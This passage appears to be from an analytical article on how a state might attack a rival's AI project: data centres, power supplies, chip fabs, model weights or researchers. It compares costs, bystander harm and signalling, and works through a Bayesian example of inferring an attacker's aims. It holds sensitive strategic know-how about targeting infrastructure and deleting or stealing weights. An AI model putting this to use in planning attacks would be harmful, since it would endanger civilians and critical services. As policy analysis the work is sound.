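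A data center's size is a rough clue to its use. Soliman suggests that a 50-megawatt site may serve local businesses, a 500-megawatt site may run cloud services for a region, and a five-gigawatt cluster could train the most advanced models. But he expects the largest sites to run critical public services too, so hitting the biggest cluster would not necessarily harm the fewest bystanders.

Companies can separate different kinds of work when a customer insists. The Intercept notes that the American government does not want its classified data mixed with civilian computing. AI companies could separate their riskiest training runs in the same way, as supporters of MAIM propose, but this would cost more and create a more obvious target.

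Gulf investors are paying $30 billion to $50 billion for each gigawatt of computing capacity, by Soliman's figures. Destroying a gigawatt cluster would therefore cause a huge economic loss, and a government could reasonably suspect that this was the purpose of the attack.

### Chip fabs

Destroying chip factories would be a poor way to show limited aims. An attacker could cut off the supply of advanced chips by hitting only a few sites, but those factories also make processors for phones and laptops, so the victim would have good reason to think the attacker wanted to weaken its whole economy.

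Chip factories also take years to replace. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. That was in peacetime, with suppliers and experienced engineers available. In 2021, carmakers built millions fewer vehicles because of a shortage of chips, mostly simpler ones than those used for AI.

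Most of the fabs that supply American AI companies are in Taiwan, which China claims. If China bombed them to slow an American project, the first people to die would be Taiwanese, and governments would probably think an invasion had begun. An American attack on fabs in mainland China would not involve a third country in the same way. But the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, so Chinese officials would probably see the attack as a violent extension of that policy.

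Sparing Taiwan's chip factories would not be very reassuring either. A country planning to conquer the island might want them intact, just as an attacker hoping to install a friendly government in Iran might have spared the oil terminal at Kharg. The Modern War Institute thinks China might also try to seize and preserve Taiwan's new AI data centres.

Some chip factories may be possible to stop without bombing them. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could disable those machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. This reported ability would be of little use against a Chinese AI project, because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell that type of machine to China.

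If a state disabled a rival's machines remotely, the attack would look milder than bombing, because the buildings and staff would survive and production might resume if the machines could be switched back on. But the victim would also learn that foreigners could stop its chip industry whenever they liked, and it might fear permanent subordination more than before.

### Model weights

Model weights are easy to copy. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A company that serves its model from several data centres needs a copy in each, and probably has backups.

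After the Amazon strikes, customers who had copies elsewhere could restore their data, while some who had kept everything in one zone lost it. The computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu says in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) that storing copies in different regions is the cheapest way to protect data. An AI company can do the same with its weights, so bombing one building is unlikely to destroy a model.

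An attacker would have to get deep into the company's systems, including its backups, to delete every copy of a model's weights. The attack could be very narrow, since it might kill nobody and leave every chip working. But the company would have to assume that the attacker had also stolen the weights, tampered with other models or entered its customers' networks. The government would probably worry about what else the attacker could reach, even if the attacker had wanted only to remove one dangerous model.

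It is also unclear how far the law protects weights, because lawyers disagree about whether data counts as an object that the targeting rules cover. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the further question of whether data could be a lawful military target.

Stealing the weights would do the least visible damage, but it would be poor evidence of limited aims. The victim could continue the project with its own copy, and the thief would have the model too. A state that feared being left behind might steal the weights only to catch up. But if it said it feared losing control of a dangerous system, the theft would contradict that claim by creating another copy to control.

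Theft combined with bombing would be especially alarming. An attacker that copied a model and then destroyed the cluster that trained it would gain the model while slowing its rival, which is what a state seeking AI dominance would want.

### The five target classes compared

The table adds power supplies and researchers to these three classes. A dagger (†) marks an inference. The other entries are based on past attacks, published estimates or ordinary construction times, but none of those attacks was meant to stop an AI project.

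| Target | What the victim loses | Time to restore | Who else is harmed | Number of sites | Wider aims the attack would also fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cluster | Chips, buildings and any data without copies | One and a half to three years to build a data centre | Banks, shops and other customers | A few dozen for most of a country's computing power | Scaring off investors; weakening the armed forces |
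| Power supply | Electricity, and perhaps large transformers | Hours, or two to three years for new transformers | Homes, hospitals and waterworks on the same grid | One or a few per cluster† | Pressure on civilians; cover for a larger attack |
| Chip fabs | Future chips | About three and a half years for one recent factory | Makers of phones, computers and cars; Taiwan† | Probably ten or fewer leading sites | Economic subordination; conquest of Taiwan† |
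| Model weights, deleted | The trained model | Hours or days from a copy; months to train again† | The model's users† | Unknown number of copies† | Preparation for a wider cyberattack† |
| Model weights, stolen | Exclusive possession of the model | Impossible to undo† | Nobody at first† | One copy is enough† | Overtaking the victim† |
| Researchers | Skills and unpublished experience | Years for weapons scientists; unknown for AI† | Families, universities and foreign governments | Dozens to thousands of people† | Keeping the country weak permanently† |

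An attacker trying to show limited aims would do best to choose a remote cluster that trains models and serves no customers. But the victim would still have to decide whether many more attacks would follow.

### A strike on one remote site

Suppose a state destroys such a cluster in a desert at night. It announces that it wanted to stop one dangerous project and that it has no further demands. The victim has several other clusters and cannot tell whether they are next.

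Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the attack the victim thought it equally likely that the attacker had limited aims or wanted to keep the victim permanently behind in AI. An attacker with limited aims would hit only this site with probability 0.8. One with unlimited aims would do so with probability 0.4, perhaps to test the victim's reaction before hitting others. After seeing only this site hit, the victim's belief in limited aims rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

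How much the victim can learn next about the attacker's aims depends on whether it moves or pauses the project. If it moves the project to another cluster, even an attacker with limited aims has a reason to strike again. Suppose such an attacker would strike again with probability 0.7, and an attacker with unlimited aims with probability 0.9. If the victim pauses the project instead, the probability falls to 0.05 for the attacker with limited aims and stays at 0.9 for the one with unlimited aims.

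| What the victim does | What the attacker does next | Belief in limited aims |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the project | Bombs the new site | 0.61 |
| Moves the project | Holds back | 0.86 |
| Pauses the project | Bombs another site | 0.10 |
| Pauses the project | Holds back | 0.95 |

A second strike would be very strong evidence of wider aims if the victim had paused the project, but poor evidence if the victim had only moved it, although it would probably cause outrage even then. The victim therefore learns most about the attacker by pausing as the attacker asked, which may mean falling behind a rival that is still training its own models.

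Even then, the attacker's restraint may be only weak evidence of limited aims. An attacker that wants to keep the victim behind has less reason to bomb anything else while the project is paused, because the pause already achieves that aim. If the pause lowers the probability that such an attacker strikes again from 0.9 to 0.2, then seeing no further strike raises the victim's belief in limited aims only from 0.67 to 0.70.

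The attacker could offer better evidence by pausing its own most advanced training at the same time. A state that feared a dangerous system might accept a pause, while one seeking dominance would give up the lead it had just gained. If the fearful state would pause with probability 0.5 and the dominance-seeking state with probability 0.05, then after a confirmed pause the victim's belief that the attacker's aims were limited would rise from 0.67 to 0.95. But the victim would need inspectors inside the attacker's data centres to confirm the pause, and it might have to decide whether to retaliate long before they arrived.
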